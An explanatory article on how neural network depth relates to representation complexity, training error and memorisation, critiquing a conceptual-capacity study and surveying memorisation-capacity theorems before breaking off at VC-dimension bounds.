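# How network depth affects representation complexity, training error and memorisation

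## What are depth, memorisation and representation complexity?

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the thing in it, by passing numbers through a series of layers. The network's depth is the number of layers an input passes through, and its width is the number of units in a layer. The designer chooses both before training. Depth affects how complicated a function the network can compute, how closely training can fit that function to a set of examples, and how much the network stores about individual examples.

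### A small image classifier

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs, each showing one of ten kinds of thing, such as a ship, a frog or a truck. Researchers usually train on 50,000 of them and test on the other 10,000. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several networks on CIFAR-10, including one simple enough to analyse by hand.

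They cropped each photograph to 28 by 28 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each image becomes a list of 2,352 numbers. The network has one layer of 512 units between its input and output, called a hidden layer. Each unit multiplies each number in the list by a separate weight, adds up the results and adds a constant called the bias. It then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU) rule, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The 512 resulting numbers are the layer's representation of the image. An output layer of ten units turns them into ten scores, one per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

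Each hidden unit has 2,353 adjustable numbers, or parameters, and each output unit has 513, so the network has 512 × 2,353 + 10 × 513 = 1,209,866 parameters, nearly all of them in the hidden layer. The ReLU rule makes further layers useful. Without it, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because a linear function of a linear function is still linear.

Training starts from random weights. The algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, takes a small batch of images, computes how far the scores are from the right answers, and nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the discrepancy. It goes through the whole training set many times. Training error is the share of training images that the network then gets wrong:

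training error = (number of wrong answers on the training set) / (size of the training set)

Test error is the same fraction on images not used in training. It estimates the probability of a mistake on a new image from the same source, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) calls the true risk.

Researchers commonly count depth either by hidden layers alone or with the output layer included. Zhang and colleagues do both. In their experiments they label this network by its one hidden layer, but in their theory they call a network of the same form "two-layer".

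### Ability, training and generalisation

Expressivity concerns which functions a network can compute with some choice of weights. Zhang and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any desired outputs on n inputs of d numbers each. For the CIFAR-10 training set, this is 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the small classifier.

The construction projects all the images onto a line, so that they become n distinct points. Choosing the line takes d weights. Each image has a hidden unit that switches on just before that image's point, so the first image activates only the first unit, the second image activates the first two, and so on. One can then set the output weights in order, each correcting the output for the next image without changing the outputs for earlier ones. So a network can fit any labels with one hidden layer if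 the layer is wide enough, which here would take 50,000 units.

That proof gives no reason to expect gradient descent to find such weights. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, define the effective capacity of a training procedure as the set of functions it can reach on at least one dataset. Training also favours some functions in that set over others that fit the data equally well, a tendency called inductive bias. For instance, in linear models with more weights than examples, stochastic gradient descent started from zero finds the fitting solution whose weights have the smallest norm.

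Finally, generalisation is how well a network performs on new inputs. People often confuse these concepts. A proof that deep networks can represent very complex functions does not show that trained networks do. Training error may be high because training failed to find weights that fit the data perfectly, even though such weights exist. A training error of zero, which researchers call interpolation, is compatible with almost any test error.

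### The random-label test

That last point comes from an experiment that also provides the working definition of memorisation. The experiment replaces every training image's label with one drawn at random from the ten classes, so no rule connects image to label. If the network's accuracy on the training images is still well above the 10% expected from guessing, it must have stored the answers.

Zhang and colleagues ran this test on the small classifier and on a version with three hidden layers of 512 units each. The figures below are for training without extra measures against overfitting.

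| Hidden layers | Labels | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | 0.0% | 49.5% |
| 1 | random | 0.7% | 89.4% |
| 3 | true | 0.0% | 47.6% |
| 3 | random | 0.0% | 89.5% |

Larger networks behaved the same way. The team trained an Inception network, a convolutional design widely used at the time, on ImageNet's 1.28 million images with random labels from a thousand classes. It reached 95.2% training accuracy, even though the team had not adjusted any training settings for the random labels.

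This was surprising in 2016, and Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why. Classical learning theory guarantees that training and test error stay close if the network can only reach a limited, simple set of functions. If gradient descent imposed such a limit, as one could hope, whatever the architecture allows, then training error on random labels should have been high, because random labels force the test error up to about 90%. Instead, it was close to zero. Yet the same networks do far better than chance on new images when trained on true labels.

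Arpit and colleagues then asked whether networks treat real data the way they treat noise. They trained a network for a single pass over the data, from 100 random starts, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network classified some examples correctly almost every time and others wrongly almost every time. With random pixels as inputs, the errors looked randomly spread across the examples. In a further experiment, they randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then fell as the network moved from learning simple shared patterns to memorising the noise.

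Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 convolutional networks on the same random labels for CIFAR-10, varying only their random starting weights. The networks ended up agreeing almost perfectly on the training images. On new images, they grew more confident and disagreed more with each other, whereas networks trained on true labels mostly agreed on new images too. Fitting more random labels also required wider networks.

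However, networks do not memorise each image independently, like separate entries in a table. Attri and Guth found that a network needs fewer passes over the data to fit a large set of random labels than a small one. On their fitted curve, reaching 95% training accuracy takes nearly 60 passes with 3,125 images and about 36 with 50,000. Arpit and colleagues had reported the opposite for noise inputs. Batch size may partly explain the disagreement, because the effect Attri and Guth found weakened, and disappeared for random pixels, when they raised batch size and learning rate along with the amount of data.

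Memorisation is easiest to identify when labels are random. For ordinary data, Feldman defines an example as memorised if the network gets its label right only when that example was in the training set. An odd-looking but correctly labelled photograph can meet this condition. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) adopts this definition as background. Such memorisation differs from overfitting, which means fitting the training data at the expense of new data. When Becker and colleagues penalised networks for holding information that identifies single images, test accuracy rose by 1.5 points on ImageNet with one architecture and fell on CIFAR-100 with another. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) mixes random labels with labels that follow a rule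 in one training set, and scores the network separately on each.

### What "complexity" can mean

Researchers use the phrase "complexity of a representation" for at least four different quantities.

- **Linear regions.** A ReLU network acts as one linear function within each of many pieces of input space, and *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) treats the number of pieces as a measure of the complexity a network can represent.
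- **Rank.** This is the number of independent directions that a layer's activations span, so a layer of 512 units whose activations all lie in a plane through the origin has rank two.
- **Diversity of local functions.** Conceptual capacity, which Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson (2021), in *Conceptual capacity and effective complexity of neural networks*, introduced, is an entropy in bits that grows as the network's linear approximations around different training inputs become more varied.
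- **Layers needed.** Ren, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Disentangling Feature Components of Various Complexity from DNNs*, define the complexity of a feature as the smallest number of nonlinear layers that can compute it.

These measures can give conflicting results for the same network. Suppose every ReLU in a deep network stays on for every image. The network is then a single linear function, with one linear region and a conceptual capacity of zero, yet the activations in a layer of 512 units may span all 512 directions. A trained network can also be less complex than its architecture permits. For example, Ren and colleagues note that a deep network fitted to a linear regression problem can have far simpler features than its depth would allow.

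A low score on one of these measures is not by itself evidence of good generalisation. The proven guarantees concern the whole class of functions a procedure may return. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem linking the simplicity of an individual trained network to low test error, so evidence for that link has to come from experiments.

### Three ways to add depth

Suppose we want to know how two more hidden layers would affect the small classifier. We can add them in three ways, each of which produces a different network.

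| Network | Hidden layers an input passes through | Width | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 512 | 1,209,866 |
| Deeper at fixed width | 3 | 512 | 1,735,178 |
| Deeper at a fixed budget | 3 | 386 | 1,210,892 |
| Deeper by looping | 3 | 512 | 1,472,522 |

At a fixed width of 512, each new layer adds 512 × 513 = 262,656 parameters. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the deeper network's test error on true labels was about two percentage points lower, but it also had 43% more parameters, so we cannot separate the effect of depth from that of parameter count.

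Holding the parameter budget fixed removes that problem but forces the layers to become narrower. In this classifier the width falls moderately, from 512 units to 386, because most of the parameters connect to the pixels and depth does not multiply them. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the width has to fall more, because the parameters in the layers grow roughly with depth times the square of width. *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) splits 100,000 parameters into one layer of width 125, two of 89, four of 63, eight of 45 or ten of 40, which keeps depth times squared width near 16,000. If the deepest model in such a series performs poorly, its narrow layers might be the cause. *Step by Step Network* (2025) cites theoretical results that a network below a certain width cannot approximate every function,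 however many layers it has.

Looping passes the input through the same layers repeatedly. The looped classifier in the table stores two hidden layers and runs the second one twice. Running it ten times would leave the parameter count unchanged, but each answer would take more computation. Looping saves more parameters in language models. *Loopback Transformer* (Ouyang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares a standard model of 20 distinct layers with a plain looped model that also runs 20 layers but stores only eight. Excluding parameters that handle the vocabulary, the standard model has 141.6 million and the looped one has 56.6 million. To test the effect of extra steps without extra storage, a looped model must be compared with one that stores the same layers and runs them fewer times. Comparing it with a standard model of equal depth instead tests the effect of having fewer parameters.

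Szymanski and colleagues compared networks of different depths with the same number of parameters. They suggested that deeper networks memorise concepts better suited to generalisation, rather than simply memorising less.

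## Where does the claim that deeper networks memorise better concepts come from?

Szymanski and colleagues' suggestion that deeper networks memorise better concepts comes from a single experiment, which they describe in two paragraphs near the end of their paper. The rest of the paper mostly introduces and tests a measure called conceptual capacity, and they were "curious" how architecture would affect it. They computed it for networks of different depths and found that, beyond a certain depth, conceptual capacity held steady while training error fell slightly. Whether this supports their suggestion depends on what the measure responds to.

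The term "concept" comes from PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a branch of learning theory, where it means a rule that assigns labels to inputs. In this paper the concepts are linear rules, one for each training input. They need not correspond to anything a person would call a concept, such as a wheel or a wing.

### How to compute conceptual capacity

The calculation relies on the fact that a ReLU network acts as one linear function near any given input. The units that the input switches on determine the function. The same three authors had used this local linearity in *Switched linear projections for neural network interpretability* (2019).

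There are four steps:

1. At each training input a, replace the network f with its linear approximation, f(a) + f′(a)·(x − a), where f′(a) is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. A network with ten classes has ten outputs and therefore ten such functions, which together make up one linear classifier.
2. Run each of the N linear classifiers on all N inputs and record the labels.
3. For each pair of classifiers, compute the share of inputs to which they give the same label. These shares form an N × N similarity matrix, with ones on the diagonal.
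4. Find the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_N of the matrix, divide each by their sum, and take the entropy of the result.

The conceptual capacity K, in bits, is then

K = −Σᵢ λ̂ᵢ log₂ λ̂ᵢ, where λ̂ᵢ = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ

and 0 log 0 counts as zero. Roughly, each eigenvalue gives the weight of one independent pattern of agreement among the classifiers. If one eigenvalue dominates, the network treats nearly all inputs by the same rule and K is low. If many eigenvalues have similar sizes, K is high. The authors took the formula from quantum physics, where it gives the von Neumann entropy of a mixture of states.

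A network with one input number and two hidden units is small enough to check by hand:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 2.5) − 1.5

Suppose it answers "yes" when f(x) is positive, and the training inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The outputs are −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so the network answers "yes" for the middle two inputs and "no" for the outer two. No single linear rule could do this. At inputs 1 and 2 only the first unit is on, and the network equals x − 1.5. At inputs 3 and 4 both units are on, and it equals 3.5 − x. These are the two linear classifiers' answers:

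| Classifier | Taken at inputs | Label for 1 | Label for 2 | Label for 3 | Label for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x − 1.5 | 1 and 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 3.5 − x | 3 and 4 | yes | yes | yes | no |

The four inputs thus fall into two identical pairs, and the pairs agree on half of the inputs. The similarity matrix has two rows of (1, 1, ½, ½) and two of (½, ½, 1, 1). Its eigenvalues are 3, 1, 0 and 0, which normalise to 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0. The capacity is 0.75 × log₂(4/3) + 0.25 × log₂ 4 = 0.31 + 0.50 = 0.81 bits.

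If all four classifiers agreed on every input, the eigenvalues would be 4, 0, 0 and 0, and the capacity would be zero. This would happen if the second unit never switched on, or if it changed the function's slope without changing any labels, because the comparison uses only labels. If the two pairs disagreed with each other on every input, the eigenvalues would be 2, 2, 0 and 0, and the capacity would be one bit.

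K has two upper bounds. A network with M ReLU units has at most 2^M combinations of units switched on and off, so K cannot exceed M bits. N inputs give at most N different classifiers, so K also cannot exceed log₂ N bits. In the example, both bounds are two bits. In a realistic network, log₂ N is the smaller bound, at 12.6 bits for 6,000 images. With ten classes, the bound falls to about 11.8 bits, because classifiers choosing among ten labels must agree on at least a tenth of the images on average.

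The quantity 2^K is easier to interpret than K because it can be read as an effective number of concepts. In the example it is about 1.75, because the two concepts partly overlap. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, later proposed the same calculation as a general measure of diversity for any collection of items, using any suitable measure of similarity between them. They applied it to generated molecules, images and text, and interpret the result as the effective number of dissimilar items in the collection.

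### Does the score track memorisation?

Szymanski and colleagues expected a network that memorises more to use more concepts, with more equal eigenvalues, and therefore to have a higher capacity. They first trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 units on each of three toy datasets of 120 points in a plane. In one, two classes formed interlocking spirals. The others were an XOR pattern, in which opposite corners share a class, and a pair of classes that a straight line can separate. In all three cases nearly every training point had its own linear function, so counting the functions would not have distinguished the networks. But the entropy was highest for the spirals and lowest for the classes that a line can separate.

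Most of the further tests follow *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017), which sets out what a complexity measure should do if it is to explain generalisation. For example, it should give much lower values to networks trained on true labels than to networks trained on random ones. Szymanski and colleagues checked this with two standard convolutional networks: VGG16, which has 16 layers of weights, and ResNet101, which has 101 layers and skip connections that add a layer's input to its output. They trained each network on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with true and with random labels, and stopped when training error reached zero. In all four comparisons, the network trained on true labels had the lower capacity.

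Oddly, ResNet101 had a lower capacity when trained on random labels for CIFAR-10 than on random labels for MNIST, although CIFAR-10 is the harder dataset. The authors suggest that the network could find spurious patterns in the photographs' noisy backgrounds and attach the random labels to them, whereas the digits have clean backgrounds. If they are right, this is a problem for the later claim about depth, because it would mean that a network can memorise random labels with fewer concepts by using accidental features of the images, and such concepts are useless for new images.

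The strongest evidence for the measure comes from an experiment with "confusion sets", which Neyshabur and colleagues designed. Szymanski and colleagues took 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with true labels and added 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 or 5,000 images with random labels. They trained VGG16 and ResNet101 to zero error four times on each combination and measured capacity on the 10,000 correctly labelled images. A larger confusion set forces the network to fit more noise, so its test error rises even though it still classifies all of the original 10,000 correctly. Within each architecture, capacity rose with test error.

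However, a larger confusion set also means more images to fit, and that alone might raise capacity. A second version of the experiment therefore added correctly labelled images to bring every training set to 15,000. The correlation remained, though the results for ResNet101 were noisy. So among networks of the same architecture that all fit the same images perfectly, higher capacity seems to go with more memorised noise.

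The evidence is much weaker when the architecture changes. Neyshabur and colleagues had also asked that a measure explain why larger networks can generalise better. In their experiment on MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough to fit the training data, yet networks with more units had lower test error, so a good measure should fall as units are added. Szymanski and colleagues ran a looser test, comparing VGG16 (33.6 million parameters) and ResNet101 (42.7 million) with a small network that has two convolutional layers (2.4 million). They found that capacity does not necessarily grow with size and counted this as meeting the requirement, but the three networks differ in much more than the number of units.

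The same comparison produced a counterexample to the idea that lower capacity means better generalisation. ResNet101 had the lowest capacity of the three networks, but a higher test error than VGG16 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The authors compare this to support vector machines, an older type of classifier, where a wider margin between the classes indicates a simpler solution only among machines that use the same kernel (the function that determines how the machine compares inputs). They suggest that different architectures may similarly produce different "concept spaces", so that comparing their capacities does little to predict which will generalise better. Lower capacity did accompany better generalisation when they compared versions of VGG16 and the small network with sigmoid units, which respond smoothly instead of switching on and off. They think these two designs may be similar enough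 to compare.

Capacity can also be low because training failed. In one VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10, capacity was relatively high at the random starting weights, fell as training began, and then rose as the network learned to label more of the training images. It dipped between passes 60 and 80, when the network generalised best. After pass 91 the training algorithm became unstable, and capacity dropped to zero as the network lost its ability to generalise. The authors suspect that its ReLU units had become stuck in the "on" state.

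### The depth experiment

To study depth, Szymanski and colleagues built fully connected ReLU networks with different numbers of layers, L, and adjusted the width so that each had about 4.6 million parameters. They do not make clear whether L includes the output layer. At each depth, they created five networks with different random weights. They measured the capacity of each network before and after training on CIFAR-10, using three samples of 6,000 training images.

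With the total number of parameters fixed, adding layers narrows them only a little here, as in the small classifier, because most of the parameters are in the first layer. The images had been enlarged to 48 by 48 pixels, so each has 6,912 input numbers. The fixed total then works out to about 664 units in a single hidden layer, 570 in each of three, or 427 in each of ten. Narrow layers are therefore unlikely to have been the main influence on the results, unless the series included much deeper networks.

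All networks were trained on the same schedule of 200 passes over 45,000 images, in batches of 128, with the Adam algorithm (a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight). The learning rate started at 0.0001 and fell by a factor of ten every 100 passes. The final weights for each network came from the pass with the lowest error on another 5,000 images set aside for validation.

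Before training, deeper networks had a higher conceptual capacity on average. After training, capacity held steady as depth increased from L = 3 upwards, while training error fell "marginally", in the authors' word. Networks below L = 3 had low capacity and fitted the training data poorly.

The authors concluded that a deeper architecture does not simply reduce memorisation, and that deeper networks instead "memorise concepts more suitable for generalisation". They wrote that the internal representation in the shallowest networks had not reached the complexity needed for a perfect fit. But the low complexity may be a result of the poor fit rather than its cause. In the VGG16 run, capacity rose while the network was learning to label its training data, so low capacity may simply be a sign that training had not got far. Zhang and colleagues fitted CIFAR-10 perfectly with one hidden layer and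 about a quarter as many parameters, so a lack of expressivity is also unlikely to explain the poor fit.

### Does the conclusion follow?

The argument seems to go as follows. Capacity measures how much a network memorises. It does not change from L = 3 upwards, so deeper networks memorise as much as shallower ones. But they make fewer errors on the training set, so what they memorise must be better. On this reading, the evidence shows at most that the deeper networks' concepts are better for fitting the training data. The figure plots test error, the error on new images, next to training error, but the authors discuss only training error in the accompanying text. If test error fell steadily with depth, that would be a reason to think the deeper networks had learned something more useful, although it would still not show that they had memorised it. If test error was flat or rose, this experiment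 would not support the claim.

The reported training error is hard to interpret because it was measured at the weights with the best validation error, so it is generally not the lowest that each network reached. Suppose two networks would both reach zero training error after 200 passes, but the deeper one learns faster and has fitted slightly more of the training set when its validation error is lowest. The deeper network would then show a slightly lower training error even if its concepts were no better. Using a single learning-rate schedule for all depths makes this more plausible, since the schedule may have suited some depths better than others.

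Choosing the weights this way also means that the experiment may contain little memorisation to explain. If these networks learned shared patterns before noise, as those of Arpit and colleagues did, training may have reached the best validation error before most of the memorisation would have taken place. The random-label and confusion-set experiments compared networks of one architecture, all with zero training error, so every network was known to have fitted all of the noise. The depth experiment changes both conditions, so the validation from those earlier experiments does not carry over to it.

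Even a perfect measure of diversity would not show which concepts a network has. For example, four photographs might show a frog on a green background, a frog on grey, a truck on green and a truck on grey. One network might use one linear classifier for both frogs and a different one for both trucks, while a second network uses one for the green photographs and a different one for the grey. If the two classifiers in each network agree on half of the photographs, both networks have a capacity of 0.81 bits, as in the earlier example. Both may also label all four photographs correctly, but the network that groups by object would probably do better on a frog in the snow. So when a deeper and a shallower network have equal capacity, the deeper one may have better or worse concepts.

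In their work on the Vendi Score, Friedman and Dieng treat this as a general limit of such measures. The score does not depend on the order of the items. Because it measures only diversity, they advise using it with a separate measure of quality. In the depth experiment, the natural measure of quality would be test error. Szymanski and colleagues themselves call conceptual capacity a possibly "fairly crude" measure, because it reflects only the volume of the concept space, not how concepts are distributed within it.

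They did define a way to detect that two networks use different concepts. Conceptual divergence averages the two networks' similarity matrices over the same inputs, computes the capacity of the average, and subtracts the mean of the two separate capacities:

CD(f, g) = K(average of f and g) − ½ (K(f) + K(g))

For the two networks with the frogs and trucks, the averaged matrix has eigenvalues 3, ½, ½ and 0 and a capacity of 1.06 bits, so the divergence is 0.25 bits even though their capacities are equal. Measuring the divergence between deep and shallow networks could have shown whether their concepts differed at all, which the claim requires, though not whose concepts were better. The paper reports divergences between its three convolutional architectures, between networks from the confusion-set experiment, and between stages of VGG16's training, but none for the networks of different depths.

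Capacities may also not be comparable across depths. The authors warn that comparisons between architectures may be meaningless if the concept spaces are very different. Neyshabur and colleagues had argued more generally that complexity is meaningful only within a specific class of networks, such as one architecture or one network size. It is reasonable to expect plain fully connected networks of different depths to resemble each other much more than VGG16 resembles ResNet101, and the authors could have used the divergence measure to test this. But when they compared four ResNet101 networks from the confusion-set experiment, most were about as far from each other as from the VGG16 networks. If the concept spaces of networks with the same architecture can differ this much, similarity between depths needs evidence too.

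How far to trust the measure also depends on how widely researchers have tested it. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks with systematically varied settings, evaluated over 40 complexity measures on them, and found surprising failures in some of the measures. They noted that most papers proposing a measure study only a small set of models, so it is unclear whether the conclusions hold in other settings. Szymanski and colleagues' paper likewise covers only a handful of architectures and two image datasets.

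Zhang and Louis (2025) argued in *Position* that many measures computed on trained networks are fragile. Changing the learning rate or the variant of stochastic gradient descent can reverse the trend in a measure while barely affecting the network's performance. Their clearest example is the path norm, which is built from products of weights along paths through the network. Conceptual capacity is also computed on trained networks, and it may be fragile in the same way. The depth experiment used a single training schedule, so repeating it with other learning rates would show whether capacity still levels off at L = 3. In the confusion-set experiment, VGG16 was trained with stochastic gradient descent and ResNet101 with Adam, so part of the gap in capacity between them could come from the training algorithm.

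There was also some evidence against the first half of the claim, that depth does not simply reduce memorisation. *Detecting Learning vs Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) used a different test for memorisation and found that adding hidden layers to fully connected networks reduced it. A flat conceptual capacity does not settle the question, because the measure also depends on the complexity of the task. The spiral network had a higher capacity than the others even though it had no random labels to memorise. Capacity could stay level because memorisation did, or because the network memorised less while learning a more complicated shared rule.

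*Conceptual complexity of neural networks*, the journal version of the paper (*Neurocomputing*, 2022; listed on the University of Otago's *Lech Szymanski* page), revises the measure. It divides conceptual capacity by a measure of how well separated the concepts for different classes are, and reports that the resulting score correlates with generalisation. This partly addresses the problem with the frogs and trucks. In the network that groups by object, classifiers taken at a frog and at a truck agree on half of the photographs. In the network that groups by background, they agree on three quarters on average, so the concepts for the two classes are less distinct. The new score should therefore be higher for the network that relies on backgrounds, although conceptual capacity is the same for both.

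## Why do very shallow networks fail to fit their training data?

A network can fail to fit its training data for three reasons. Its design may make a fit impossible, whatever its weights and however many units it has. Its design may be suitable, but the network may be too small. Or training may fail to find weights that fit the data, even though they exist. Szymanski and colleagues attributed the poor fit of their shallowest networks to an internal representation that had not reached the necessary complexity, which suggests that the limit lay in the networks rather than in their training. Mathematicians have proved how large a network must be to fit n examples, which makes it possible to check this explanation.

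In these theorems, a network "memorises" n inputs if, for any labels assigned to them, some choice of weights produces those labels. This describes the network's expressivity. A network that can memorise its training inputs could fit random labels, so it could also fit the true ones.

### Without a hidden layer

Take the four points (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and suppose the network should answer "yes" when exactly one of the two numbers is 1. This is the XOR problem. A network without a hidden layer computes

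f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

and answers "yes" when f is positive. Its outputs at (0, 0) and (1, 1) are b and w₁ + w₂ + b, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b. Its outputs at (0, 1) and (1, 0) are w₂ + b and w₁ + b, which add up to the same number. But the correct answers require a positive sum for the "yes" points and a sum of zero or less for the "no" points. No weights can meet both requirements, so longer training would not help.

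Two hidden units solve the problem:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

This function is 1 at the two "yes" points and 0 at the others. The hidden layer represents both "yes" points as (1, 0) and the "no" points as (0, 0) and (2, 1). A straight line can separate the "yes" representations from the "no" ones, although no line separates the original points.

In general, a linear yes-or-no classifier can produce every possible labelling of at most d + 1 inputs with d numbers each. CIFAR-10 images have 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers each, so the limit is 3,073 images. The classifier cannot fit every possible labelling of a larger set, but it may still fit the true labels.

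### One hidden layer

A network with a hidden layer can always fit its training data if the layer is wide enough. Zhang and colleagues proved this with a construction that the XOR points can illustrate.

1. Project the inputs onto a line. With the direction (2, 1), the four points land at 0, 1, 2 and 3.
2. Set one hidden unit's threshold just before each position, here at −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. A unit outputs the distance from its threshold to the input's position, or zero if the position comes before the threshold.
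3. Choose the output weights w₁ to w₄ so that the weighted sum of the units' outputs equals the target at every point.

| Point | Position | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The matrix of the units' outputs is triangular, so one can solve the equations from the top row down. The first row gives 0.5w₁ = 0, so w₁ = 0. The second then gives w₂ = 2, the third w₃ = −4 and the fourth w₄ = 2. The numbers on the diagonal are always positive, so the equations have a solution for any targets.

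The direction takes d weights, and the thresholds and output weights take n each, for a total of 2n + d parameters. This count assumes that all the hidden units share one direction. In an ordinary layer, every unit has its own d weights, so the same network has n(d + 2) parameters. For 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, that is about 154 million parameters, compared with 103,072 if the units share their weights. We therefore can't use the lower figure to determine how small an ordinary network can be.

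The construction also uses more units than necessary, because it reduces inputs with d numbers to positions on a line. Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020) use all d dimensions in *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks*. They pick d inputs and take the hyperplane through them (the equivalent of a line in two dimensions or a plane in three). Two ReLU units can produce a function that, at the training inputs, is zero on one side of a boundary and equals a linear function v·x on the other. Two more units, with a slightly shifted boundary, cancel this function except in a thin slab around the hyperplane. If the slab contains only the d chosen inputs, finding a v that gives them the right outputs means solving d equations in d unknowns. Splitting all n inputs into groups of d and repeating this for each group fits them with 4⌈n/d⌉ units, where the brackets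 mean rounding up.

This saving requires the inputs to be in general position, which means that no hyperplane contains more than d of them. Otherwise one hidden layer may need almost n units. Each ReLU unit can add only one bend to the network's function along a line, so fitting n inputs on a line with zigzagging targets takes about n units. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, proved that any network with a single hidden layer of fewer than n − 2 ReLU units fails to fit some dataset of n different inputs.

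### How depth saves units and parameters

A second hidden layer removes the need for general position. Yun and colleagues proved that two hidden layers of about 2√n ReLU units each can fit any n different inputs, if the target for each input is a single number. For 50,000 images, two layers of about 450 units can replace one of 50,000. Each unit then has to handle √n/2 inputs on average instead of specialising in one, and the proof chooses the weights so that each input activates a different combination of units.

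Two layers of this size have 4n connections between them, so the network still has more than n parameters. Eduardo Sontag proved in 1997 that if the number of parameters grows more slowly than n, some sets of n inputs can be labelled in ways that the network cannot fit.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters*, avoided this limit by assuming that the inputs are not too close together. If the largest distance between two inputs is less than Δ times the smallest, about n^(2/3) + log Δ parameters are enough to memorise n inputs, even in a network three units wide. The assumption is mild for images, because pixel values are whole numbers. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, their formula puts log₂ Δ below 14. They calculate that 0.7 million parameters could fit a million ImageNet images with a thousand classes.

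Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, reduced the number of weights needed to memorise n examples to about √n, using a network 12 units wide and about √n layers deep. They assume that the inputs have bounded size and are at least a minimum distance apart. The network also needs d weights to take in a d-dimensional input, and for CIFAR-10, d is far larger than √n.

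Their construction again projects the inputs onto a line, and packs many labels into each weight. Suppose one stretch of the line has inputs at positions 3, 7, 12 and 14, with labels 2, 5, 1 and 9. The network can store the positions as the single number 03071214 and the labels as 2519. Given an input at position 12, its layers split off one stored position at a time until they find a match, then output the corresponding digit of the second number, which is 1. Putting more inputs in each stretch reduces the number of stored numbers but requires more layers to unpack them. The two balance when the n inputs are divided into about √n stretches of about √n inputs each.

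When depth is limited to about L layers, with L at most √n, Vardi and colleagues split the data into groups of L² inputs, build a narrow network for each group, and place these networks side by side. The combined network uses about n/L parameters. The table compares the constructions, leaving out logarithmic factors and, for the two deepest, the weights for reading the input.

| Construction | Hidden layers | Parameters in an ordinary network | Condition on the inputs |
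|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 | n(d + 2) | all different |
| Bubeck and colleagues | 1 | about 4n | general position |
| Yun and colleagues | 2 | about 4n + 2d√n | all different |
| Park and colleagues | about n^(2/3) | about n^(2/3) | well separated |
| Vardi and colleagues | about √n | about √n | well separated |

The smallest networks need extremely precise weights. In Vardi and colleagues' network, a weight can take about √n bits, or hundreds of bits for 50,000 images, whereas networks normally train with 32 or fewer. They also proved that networks this small can't avoid needing extra precision, because fitting any labels on n inputs with n^(1−ε) parameters takes about n^ε bits per weight. At fixed precision, the number of parameters has to grow almost in proportion to n, however deep the network is. Yu, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought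 through Memorization Capabilities*, reached a similar conclusion for fixed-precision transformers. So in practice, depth can reduce the number of parameters much less than the √n result might suggest.

Networks that fit the data with very few parameters may also generalise badly. In *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied examples drawn at random from a source in which the two classes are a minimum distance apart. They showed that, for almost any such source, some network with about √n parameters fits a training set of n examples but does not generalise. They also showed that each source has a fixed number of parameters that is enough to fit a training set of any size. But no efficient algorithm can find all of these networks unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. So a small network that fits the data can exist even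 if there is no practical way to train it.

### Does depth raise the limit?

The constructions give network sizes that are sufficient. To find the sizes that are necessary, theorists use the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest m for which the network can produce all 2^m yes-or-no labellings of at least one set of m inputs. A network that can fit any labels on every set of m inputs must have a VC dimension of at least m, so an upper bound on the VC dimension also limits how many arbitrary examples the network can be sure to fit.

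Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, bounded the largest VC dimension, D, of any ReLU network with W parameters and L layers, counting the output layer:

c · WL log(W/L) ≤ D ≤ C · WL log W

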